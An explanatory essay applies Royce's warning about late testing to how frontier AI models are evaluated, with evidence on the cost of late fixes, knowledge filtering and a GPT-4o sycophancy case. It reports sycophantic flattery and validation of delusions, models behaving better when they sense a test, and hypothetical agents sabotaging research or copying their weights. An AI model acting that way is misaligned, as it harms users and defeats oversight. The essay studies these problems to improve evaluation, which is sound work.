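# Royce's warning about testing last, and the evaluation of frontier AI models before release

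## Royce's argument and the stages at which an AI model can be tested

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and computer code, and many now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before releasing a model to customers or the public, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually tests the model's abilities and behaviour, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network or whether it flatters users instead of correcting them. This is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers have also worked mostly at this stage, and mostly from outside the company's own systems.

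In August 1970 Winston Royce warned, in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*, that a project which first tests its whole system at the end will find its worst faults when they are most expensive to correct. People have cited his short paper to support nearly opposite positions. Companies build AI models very differently from the spacecraft software Royce worked on, and whether his warning applies to them depends a good deal on exactly what he claimed.

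### Faults that appear only when the whole system runs

Royce had spent nine years working mostly on software for planning spacecraft missions, sending commands to the craft and analysing flights afterwards. He offered what he called his personal views and prejudices, drawn from projects that had succeeded to varying degrees, and presented no data.

Royce says that when a few people write a small program that they will run themselves, two steps are enough: analysis, in which they work out the mathematics and logic, and coding. For a large system built for a paying customer, he sets out seven stages: system requirements (what the whole system has to do), software requirements (what the programs have to do), analysis, program design (how the programs will share the machine's memory and running time), coding, testing and operations. The extra stages cost money and contribute less directly to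 the product, so neither customers nor programmers like them. Royce thinks managers have to persuade both groups to accept them and then enforce them.

Ideally, corrections pass only between neighbouring stages. If a programmer finds a flaw in the design, the designer changes it, and the team's earlier decisions stand. The team also keeps a firm baseline to return to if it runs into trouble. Royce endorsed this scheme but warned that corrections spread beyond neighbouring stages once testing begins.

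Until the programs run, the team can only analyse how long they will take, how much memory they will use and how fast data will move in and out. Royce writes that testing is the first point at which these things are "experienced as distinguished from analyzed", and that nobody can analyse them precisely beforehand. Suppose a system has to turn a stream of readings into a command within two seconds. Its forty routines each do their own job correctly, but when they run together they compete for the same memory and the system takes five seconds, and the team has no faulty line of code to correct.

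This is why Royce thought such a fault forces a redesign rather than a small patch to one piece of code. The team has to either change the design substantially, which is likely to break the software requirements it is based on, or relax those requirements and reopen everything that followed from them. In effect the project is back at its beginning, and Royce says it can then overrun its schedule, costs or both by up to 100 percent, so a 30-month project could take 60 months. He does not derive the figure. It is an experienced manager's estimate of the worst case, and it would need to be checked against later measurements of the cost of late correction.

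### The half that readers leave out

Immediately after the warning, Royce explains why he has skipped over analysis and coding. He says that whole departments work on orbital mechanics, spacecraft orientation, or getting the most out of the payload. Their work is difficult and complex, but it usually ends up as a few lines of arithmetic in the program. If one of these specialists makes a mistake, Royce says, a programmer can always fix it with a small change to the code, without changing anything else in the project.

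In Royce's account, the work needed to fix a fault found late depends on whether the fault sits in one place or comes from how the parts behave together. An error in the project's hardest mathematics may take an afternoon to fix, while a system that runs too slowly, with no error in any one part, may take a year. People leave out this distinction when they cite him for the general rule that late faults take a lot of work to fix, and it is the distinction that matters most for AI models.

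Royce also called the approach "fundamentally sound", two paragraphs after writing that it "is risky and invites failure". *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, a chapter on how the paper came by its reputation, reconciles these remarks by matching "risky" to a diagram with no feedback between stages and "sound" to one in which neighbouring stages correct each other. The second match seems right. The first is harder to accept, because Royce goes on to explain the risk with a diagram that does have feedback, captioned with the complaint that the design iterations are never confined to successive steps. Letting neighbouring stages correct each other does not remove the danger he describes. A simpler reading is that he approved of the order of the stages but thought it would fail on a large project without five additions.

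### Five remedies

The first addition is to begin program design before analysis. A designer allocates memory and running time, "even at the risk of being wrong", and requires the analysts to work within that allocation. If they need more, the designer has to take it from someone else, so everyone feels the limits while there is still time to respond. Royce concedes that a design made this early may contain substantial errors, but he thinks the purpose is to discover that the machine is too small or the basic plan is wrong while the team can still revisit the requirements cheaply.

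Royce next calls for documentation, in quantities he knew programmers would resent. He would expect a 30-page specification for a 5-million-dollar piece of hardware, but wanted well over a thousand pages for software at the same price. He wanted this partly because of testing. Without good documents, only the person who wrote a piece of the program understands it, so the person who probably made the mistake also has to diagnose it.

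The remedy most people remember is to do the job twice. If a program is the first of its kind, the customer should receive the second version, at least of the critical parts. Royce suggests a 10-month pilot for a 30-month project, and perhaps a three-month pilot for a 12-month one. The pilot runs the entire process on a small scale, with people who can sense where the trouble will be and ignore the straightforward parts. It lets the team answer questions of timing and storage by experiment instead of relying on judgment, which Royce called "invariably and seriously optimistic" on such questions.

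Those three steps all aim to find problems before the test phase, which Royce still expects to use the most money, computer time and management attention, when the fewest fallback options remain. His fourth remedy is to plan and control testing. He says specialists who did not design the program should do much of it. He rejects the argument that only the designer understands the program well enough, and takes it as proof of bad documentation. A second person should read all the analysis and code for dropped minus signs and missing factors of two, because a computer is too expensive to use for finding them. The testers should then exercise every logical path through the program at least once. Most errors are simple and hide the big ones, so the simple errors have to be removed before the final checkout starts.

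Lastly, Royce wants the customer formally involved before delivery, because what a program is supposed to do remains open to wide interpretation even after both sides have agreed on it. He marks three points after the requirements stage at which the customer should review the work and commit to it.

Each of the five added steps costs money, and Royce says the money would be wasted if the simpler method worked. In his experience, the simpler method had never worked on a large project, and recovering from the failure cost far more than the five steps would have. The team still needs the final test, but the added steps mean it knows more by the time it gets there.

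### How the paper became the source of the waterfall model

The waterfall model is software development in a single sequence of stages, with testing near the end. The word "waterfall" does not occur in Royce's paper, and he did not invent the sequence. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) traces staged development to 1956 and SAGE, an American air-defence system, and treats Royce's version as an improvement on it, with feedback between stages and an early trial build. The name appeared in 1976, when Bell and Thayer's *Software Requirements* credited Royce's "excellent paper" with introducing the "waterfall" of development activities. Bell and Thayer worked at TRW, the defence contractor that also employed Boehm and Royce.

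According to *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, few people outside TRW cited the paper until 1987, when Boehm had it reprinted at a major software engineering conference. It then became convenient to cite as the origin of an older, more primitive method that newer methods could improve on. The US Department of Defense had already issued a standard in 1985 that required a strict single pass. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) reports that the standard's principal author later regretted this requirement and said he had not heard at the time of iterative development, in which a team builds and tests a system in repeated small rounds.

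Wheeler (2018), in *The Waterfall Model*, blames careless readers, who looked at the simple early diagrams and skipped the warning printed next to them. Careless reading probably explains some of the later citations, but it explains the 1985 standard less well if hardly anyone outside TRW was citing the paper by then.

*Iterative and Incremental Development*, a 1999 column in the magazine C++ Report, makes the opposite mistake. It credits Royce with something close to modern practice, in which a team releases a product in increments, each with its own analysis, design, coding and tests. Royce proposed one pilot and then one full build. Larman and Basili find "hints" of iterative development in that, which seems about right.

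### How developers make a frontier model, and where they can test it

A frontier model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody writes it line by line; a training program changes the weights whenever the network's output misses its target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of a model into six stages, which often overlap in practice.

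Developers begin by collecting and filtering data, much of it from the internet. They then carry out the first large training run, called pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It accounts for much of the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, which is now hundreds of millions of dollars. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

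Fine-tuning then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specification. They also save snapshots, or checkpoints, which are copies of the model from particular moments in its training. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists snapshots among the evidence that a company's own auditors should be able to examine.

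In the fourth stage, developers make a usable product by combining the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

The fifth stage is deployment, which can mean either internal use (also called internal deployment) or release to customers or the public. Companies often use a model internally, to write code or run experiments, well before outsiders have access. Most companies release a model through a website or programming interface that they control, so they can later replace it with an earlier version (a rollback). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights themselves, and nobody can then recall the copies.

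Finally, developers watch how people use the product and then update it, often by fine-tuning the model further. The model in use next month may therefore differ from the one that passed the tests.

A developer can test at any of these points, though each leaves something out of reach:

| When | What testers can examine | What they cannot yet see |
|---|---|---|
| During the first training run | Abilities of successive snapshots | Behaviour that fine-tuning will add or alter |
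| During fine-tuning | Abilities and behaviour, round by round | Effects of the rounds still to come |
| Before internal use | The model with the tools and permissions that staff will give it | How it acts over months of real work |
| Before release | The complete product, filters included | How large numbers of strangers will use it |
| After release | Each update, and records of real use | Nothing in time to spare the people already affected |

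AI developers have a large advantage over Royce's programmers, who could not run the whole system until they had finished coding it. That is why he told them to spend 10 months on a pilot. A snapshot is already a whole model, and anyone with access can run it and ask it questions while training continues. In principle, then, a tester can observe the whole model's behaviour before training ends.

The advantage has limits because test conditions differ from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results from tests before deployment often overstate how useful a system will be, since the tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. That finding is about usefulness and may not fully apply to safety. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Modern AI systems rarely consist of one model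 working alone, and are usually part of long chains of data, other models, computing infrastructure and people making decisions. A fault that comes from the whole chain may first appear only in deployment, however many snapshots of the model the developer has tested.

Correcting a trained model also differs from correcting the software Royce described. His analysts could fix a wrong formula with a few keystrokes because somebody had written it down. A trained model's tendencies are spread through its weights, so there is no single line to edit. A developer can train the model further, add a filter, change the standing instructions included in every conversation, or return to an earlier version. Some of these fixes are quick, but it is not obvious in advance whether one will correct a given fault or the developer will have to go back to an early stage of training.

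### Testing only before release, and testing throughout

A release gate is a point at which a model must pass tests or a review before it can be released. In a pre-deployment-only regime, the developer or an outside body evaluates the finished or nearly finished model at this gate, shortly before release. No one is required to evaluate it earlier, before the company's own staff start using it, or again after release.

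In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that tests before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. A capable AI agent working inside a company might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers before release. METR compares the case with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security applies long before anyone deploys a product. Royce worried that a late test makes correction expensive, whereas METR worries that harm may occur before the test takes place. An early test could help with both problems, but evidence that one occurs does not show that the other does.

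The alternative is continuous evaluation, which combines monitoring with repeated tests during training, before internal use, before release and afterwards. Monitoring means checking records of a model's actual use, by the company or its customers, for harmful or unexpected behaviour. Because tests cover only tasks that someone has chosen, monitoring can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but only after it has happened.

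"Continuous" testing is usually done at intervals, so a developer has to decide how often to test. It can test each time the computing power spent on training has grown by a set amount, or at fixed intervals of time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks companies' published safety policies for either schedule. It gives a score of zero on this point to one company that promises only to repeat its evaluations as a model "nears or completes training". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk standards also call for a fresh assessment after each fix, and for further fixes, a halt or a recall if the risk is still unacceptable.

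Most real arrangements mix the two approaches. Developers already alternate tests with fine-tuning, as described above, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that they combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The pre-deployment-only regime describes what outsiders have usually been able to check better than it describes everything companies do themselves. Laws and company policies now vary in how far they go beyond it.

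More frequent testing may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, because some models recognise that they may be in a test, whether or not they say so, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the tendencies that now make safety testing difficult in practice. If a model behaves well only under test, repeating the same test more often will mostly produce the same misleading result. Monitoring real use may help, and so may embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues want companies to admit these evaluators on a continuing basis.

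### Four questions to ask of each case

A fault found late supports Royce's warning only if an earlier test could have found it and correcting it then would have been easier or less harmful. Four questions help identify the cases that meet both conditions.

- When did the fault arise? If it entered during the last round of fine-tuning, no test on an earlier snapshot could have caught it. If it came from the interaction between the model and its users, perhaps no test before release could have.
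- When did someone find it? The gap between this date and the previous one is the time that earlier testing might have saved. Sometimes a tester saw the sign and nobody acted on it, and then more tests would not have been the remedy.
- What did correcting it take? This is where Royce's distinction matters: a changed instruction or a rollback is close to his minor code change, and a repeat of a long stretch of training is closer to his redesign.
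- Who bore the harm? In Royce's projects a late fault cost the contractor and the customer time and money. A fault in an AI model can also hurt users, or people outside the company who never agreed to take part in a test and did not know that the model existed.

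## Whether faults found late cost more to correct

Royce put the worst case at a doubled budget or schedule. His TRW colleague Barry Boehm made the much stronger claim that the cost of correcting a fault rises steeply with every stage a project passes through before someone finds it. This became the standard argument for testing early. Boehm's 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, shows the cost rising about a hundredfold on large projects before delivery, and less steeply on small ones.

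The argument is that a fault costs more to correct the longer it goes unnoticed, because other work comes to depend on it. If someone writes a wrong sentence in the requirements and a colleague notices the same day, they only have to change the sentence. If nobody notices for a year, other people will have written hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and several pages of the manual based on it. The Project Management Institute still teaches this claim. Its *Cost of Change on Software Teams* states that the average cost rises exponentially with delay, on modern teams as well as traditional ones.

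### The evidence behind the curve

The claim rests on much less data than its reputation suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the claim's citations and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's textbook or his related papers. They found only nine sources that drew on real projects, and they generally could no longer get the underlying figures. A 2004 paper about NASA software listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the other entries were fictitious examples. According to TechWell (2013), Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book on folklore in software engineering, believes that people had misrepresented the few studies Boehm cited, and that one of them found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

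None of this shows that the claim is false. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported, without supplying data, that on large projects a fault cost 137 and 117 times as much to correct after delivery as early on. But at NASA's Johnson Space Center, one class of non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to correct early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. The size of the effect evidently varies widely between projects.

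### What 171 projects recorded

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, with about 47,000 recorded faults. The developers timed their work on each task with a stopwatch tool and subtracted interruptions. A half-hour review by three people counted as 90 minutes. The researchers calculated the effort per fault by dividing the total time spent on a review or test by the number of faults the team removed in it. The figure therefore includes finding the fault, correcting it and checking the correction.

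The median times, in minutes, were as follows. A dash means there were fewer than 30 such faults.

| Stage at which the fault arose | First review | Test of single units | Test of combined units | Test of whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Only the rise from 8 to 24 minutes was statistically significant. Times varied so much from fault to fault that the other differences could be noise. Even at the 90th percentile of correction time, no figure rose more than threefold. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect is not a general law. They suggest that it may still occur in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods have largely removed it elsewhere.

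This does not show that late testing is harmless, because every team in the sample already tested throughout. They all used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work and then each other's at every stage, with a trained coach. (Two of the four researchers worked at the institute that developed and promotes it.) The teams removed 44 percent of their faults before coding began. Their records therefore can't be used to estimate how much effort a team that tests only at the end would need to correct a late fault.

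The projects were also small. The median team had six people and worked for 61 days, whereas Royce was writing about 30-month projects. The records stop before delivery, so they omit the stage where Boehm's curve is highest, although it rises steeply well before then. The researchers did not separate serious faults from trivial ones. They argue that very expensive corrections would show up in the upper percentiles, but a fault that forces a redesign might be one in a thousand, too rare to show up at the 90th percentile. Royce was warning about that kind of fault, and the 171 projects provide very little evidence about it.

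### When earlier testing pays for itself

Even where fixing a fault late costs more, testing earlier also costs money. The software researcher Derek Jones complains in ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* that people who recommend finding mistakes early overlook the cost of finding them. Some mistakes are cheaper to find late, because people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program.

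A simple rule puts these costs together. Let p be the chance that there is a serious fault, and d the chance that earlier tests find it if it exists. Let L be the cost of correcting it late, E the cost of correcting it early, and c the added cost of the earlier tests. Without those tests, a developer should expect to spend p × L on correction. With them, there is a p × d chance of paying E instead of L. The tests therefore pay for themselves when

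p × d × (L − E) > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, and that earlier tests would find it half the time. Correcting the fault would cost $10 million late and $2 million early. The expected saving from earlier tests is 0.1 × 0.5 × $8 million, or $400,000, so the developer should run them if they cost $250,000 and skip them if they cost $500,000. If the fault instead needs only a small change that costs $60,000 late and $50,000 early, the expected saving falls to $500, and almost no test is worth running.

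That second answer changes if the fault hurts people before anyone finds it. If it does $20 million of damage to users, and an early test would have prevented all of it, the expected saving is about $1 million, however cheap the fault is to correct. A company that counts only its own costs will ignore that damage and test too little.

The hardest number to estimate is probably d. It is zero if the test takes place before the fault arises, and evaluation awareness lowers it. The cost c is easy to underestimate because it includes pauses in training and the time staff spend on false alarms.

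### Three ways to correct a language model

For a language model, L and E depend mostly on which kind of correction the fault needs.

The cheapest kind of correction leaves the model's weights alone. The developer adds a filter or edits the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. This costs about the same whether the model finished training yesterday or last year, so L − E, the extra cost of correcting the fault late, is close to zero. It works only while the developer controls the software around the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out. Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, also depends on that control.

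Ordinary software has had a similar problem. According to a reply to Jones's post on his blog, Shape of Code (2021), faults in software built into a device used to be expensive to correct because, without a suitable connection, the customer had to send the device back or an engineer had to visit. The reply adds that an internet connection solves this but tempts companies to ship before they have tested fully. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the copies.

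Fine-tuning changes the weights and costs more, though still little compared with the original training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the main round of fine-tuning used about 4 billion.

A new training run is the most expensive correction. For that same model, which is far behind the frontier, one run took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, processors commonly used for AI training. A developer who goes back to an early stage also has to repeat every later one, including fine-tuning and testing.

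When a fault needs a new run, testing snapshots can save a lot of computing. A developer who discovers the fault a quarter of the way through the run has wasted 5,000 chip-hours on this model instead of 20,000. But the fault may not show up that early. Earlier tests can save more computing but are often less likely to find anything, so the best time to test is probably somewhere in the middle of the run, and it will differ from fault to fault.

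Fine-tuning that removes a behaviour in tests may only have covered it up, and the developer may then need a new run after all.

### Removing dangerous knowledge after training

The clearest evidence that late correction can fail concerns knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares keeping such material out of the training data with suppressing it afterwards.

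Their filter first uses a keyword search to flag any document that contains at least two terms from a list. More than 90 percent of documents pass this stage unflagged. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which flagged documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. A stricter version removed every flagged document. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on these questions, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

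For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This is further training meant to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous text. The two approaches did about equally well on ordinary tests, so a tester who looked only at the finished models would have had little reason to prefer either.

The difference appeared when the researchers tampered with the models by training them further on relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added afterwards withstood. Even without an attack, further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models. That ought to worry developers of closed models too, since they regularly update a model after correcting it.

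O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms, and that the difficulty of getting good data may hold an attacker back more than the cost of computing. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helps in those cases, so they recommend combining it with filtering.

The gap between L and E in the break-even rule is very large here. Filtering in advance took 0.83 percent of the training compute. A developer who trains on everything, finds at the release gate that the model has learned too much, and wants the more durable correction has to train again, which takes about 120 times as much compute as filtering. That ratio happens to be close to the hundredfold rise on Boehm's chart. However, the saving comes from the decision to filter, which the developer has to make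 before there is any model to test. Tests on snapshots help mainly when the filter has missed something.

Two later papers refine the method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents and dropping the whole document wastes good data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with an update in the opposite direction every 50 pre-training steps, to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for that subject.

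In the largest model tested, which had about a billion weights, 100,000 tokens of medical text were enough to undo filtering alone. Adding a standard method of removing knowledge after training raised that to 150,000 tokens, or about half as much again. Suppressing the knowledge during training raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone.

These amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens a model needs before it predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, while *Deep Ignorance* measures how well a model answers questions. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the tokens used to pre-train the model, and every method eventually failed. Nobody has yet shown that the twentyfold advantage holds for frontier models or for dangerous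 subjects.

### Correcting how a model tends to behave

For a model's tendencies, such as whether it complies with harmful requests or deceives people, the evidence does not support introducing every safety measure as early as possible. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to tamper with. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

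Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the effect of timing directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same safety material at the start, after 20 percent of training or after 60 percent. The material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusals. Each model was trained only on safe text until the material was introduced, and one model was trained only on safe text throughout.

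With standard text generation, the models that started receiving the safety material after 20 or 60 percent of training were generally the safest. Before fine-tuning, the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. Starting at the beginning worked best when the generation method discarded continuations that the model itself associates with harmful content. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of timing, but the results did not simply improve with the amount.

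Glarou and Jaggi found a similar trade-off for knowledge. In a model with 521 million weights, starting suppression 60 percent of the way through training made the medical knowledge somewhat harder to restore than suppressing it from the start. Resistance was 16 times that of filtering alone with the later start, compared with 13.5 times with the earlier one. But the later start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

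Several groups have studied a still later stage, mid-training, which falls between the bulk of pre-training and fine-tuning. A developer can start it from an existing base model, without a new pre-training run. Tice and colleagues added invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. After fine-tuning, models that had seen these documents throughout training chose the worse of two actions in 13.2 percent of test questions. When the researchers used about a tenth as many documents and added them only in a final billion tokens of training, the figure was 15.2 percent, so a developer who acted late could still get most of the benefit.

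Fine-tuning may be too late to introduce some material, though. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares using the same examples of reasoning about safety in mid-training and in fine-tuning, on a model with 4 billion weights. Harmful requests succeeded 22.8 percent of the time when the examples were used in fine-tuning, which was no better than with other fine-tuning data, but only 7.5 percent of the time when they were used in mid-training. The improvement largely survived later training without safety examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, in which two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which description of their intended behaviour was used in mid-training.

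All of these models are small, and the best reason for caution comes from a larger one. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the approach of Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model released the year before. OpenAI trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI, then gave both the same training in reasoning. The copies still differed on questions close to the documents. On realistic agentic tasks, neither differed significantly from a copy trained without the documents, and on some tests the copy with the bad examples behaved better. The researchers do not have a good explanation. A developer who corrects a tendency early has to test again after each later stage, because the correction may not last.

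Fine-tuning can do more than cover up a problem. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The resulting models improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects outside the training, and the improvement held up when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. For a fault that responds to this kind of training, L may be only slightly larger than E. If so, the main reason to look for the fault sooner is the harm the model could do before anyone corrects it.

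## GPT-4o, April 2025: a fault that passed the release tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company could reverse the update in about a day, but it may have hurt people before then. It made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem from a week later, reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

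### Changes that each looked good alone

OpenAI's engineers update GPT-4o by trying many small changes to its training separately, then combining them into one model and evaluating it. During reinforcement learning, they score the model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The model's final behaviour depends on both the signals and the weight each one gets.

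The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

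An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If one change moves ten percentage points of weight to user ratings, the frank answer still wins, by 7.1 to 6.9. If a second change moves ten more, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen the frank answer win.

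OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The explanation may also be more complicated than necessary. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the teams who analyzed the update traced the fault mainly to one change, which gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If so, the right test might have caught the fault in that change before OpenAI combined it with the others.

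### What each release check showed

OpenAI put the combined model through several checks before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
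| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version | Ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Sycophancy test | – | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings from users and then judged it partly by user ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test.

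Accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss this problem. The team thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In either case, experienced people noticed something wrong before release, and OpenAI went ahead because the users in the A/B test had liked the model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over these testers. OpenAI also concluded that it had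 made the wrong decision.

OpenAI had reason to test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. Such a test was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### A rollback to a version with some of the same fault

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the easiest kind of correction, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company was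 trying to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

The technical correction was quick because OpenAI had a firm baseline to return to, as Royce wanted a project to have. But that baseline already had some of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

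OpenAI could undo the April update in a day but took much longer to reduce the underlying tendency. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), said that dealing with sycophancy fully would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Such changes are closer to Royce's redesign than to his small change in the code. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that some users complained that GPT-5 had lost the rapport they had with GPT-4o, after which OpenAI brought the older model back for paying customers.

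Users were harmed, but it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from those few days. Georgetown Law lists several replies that people reported during the episode, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters looked at ChatGPT as a whole and do not attribute these cases to the April update.

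The best-known lawsuit is also separate from the update. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that GPT-4o's inclination towards sycophancy led to his death (Fortune, 2025). He died on April 11, according to an account of the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*. That was nearly two weeks before the rollout began, so the allegation concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. If these allegations are right, much of the harm from this behaviour came from versions that OpenAI did not withdraw in April.

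### Whether more frequent testing would have helped

The case fits Royce's warning in one respect. OpenAI tested its changes separately and first saw their combined effect in a nearly finished model. It could have combined the changes earlier and tested snapshots of the model during reinforcement learning.

Finding the fault would have needed a different test. In the break-even rule, d, the chance of finding the fault, was close to zero for OpenAI's automated tests, so running them every day would have produced more good results. Georgetown Law notes that earlier that month OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. That is worrying in general, but more time for the same tests would probably not have changed this outcome.

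A sycophancy test might have helped even if OpenAI had run it only once, just before release. The company was weighing a favourable A/B result against a few testers' feeling that something was off, and a measured rise in sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss than that feeling. If OpenAI had also tested snapshots, it might have seen which change was responsible and reduced the weight on user ratings before finishing the model.

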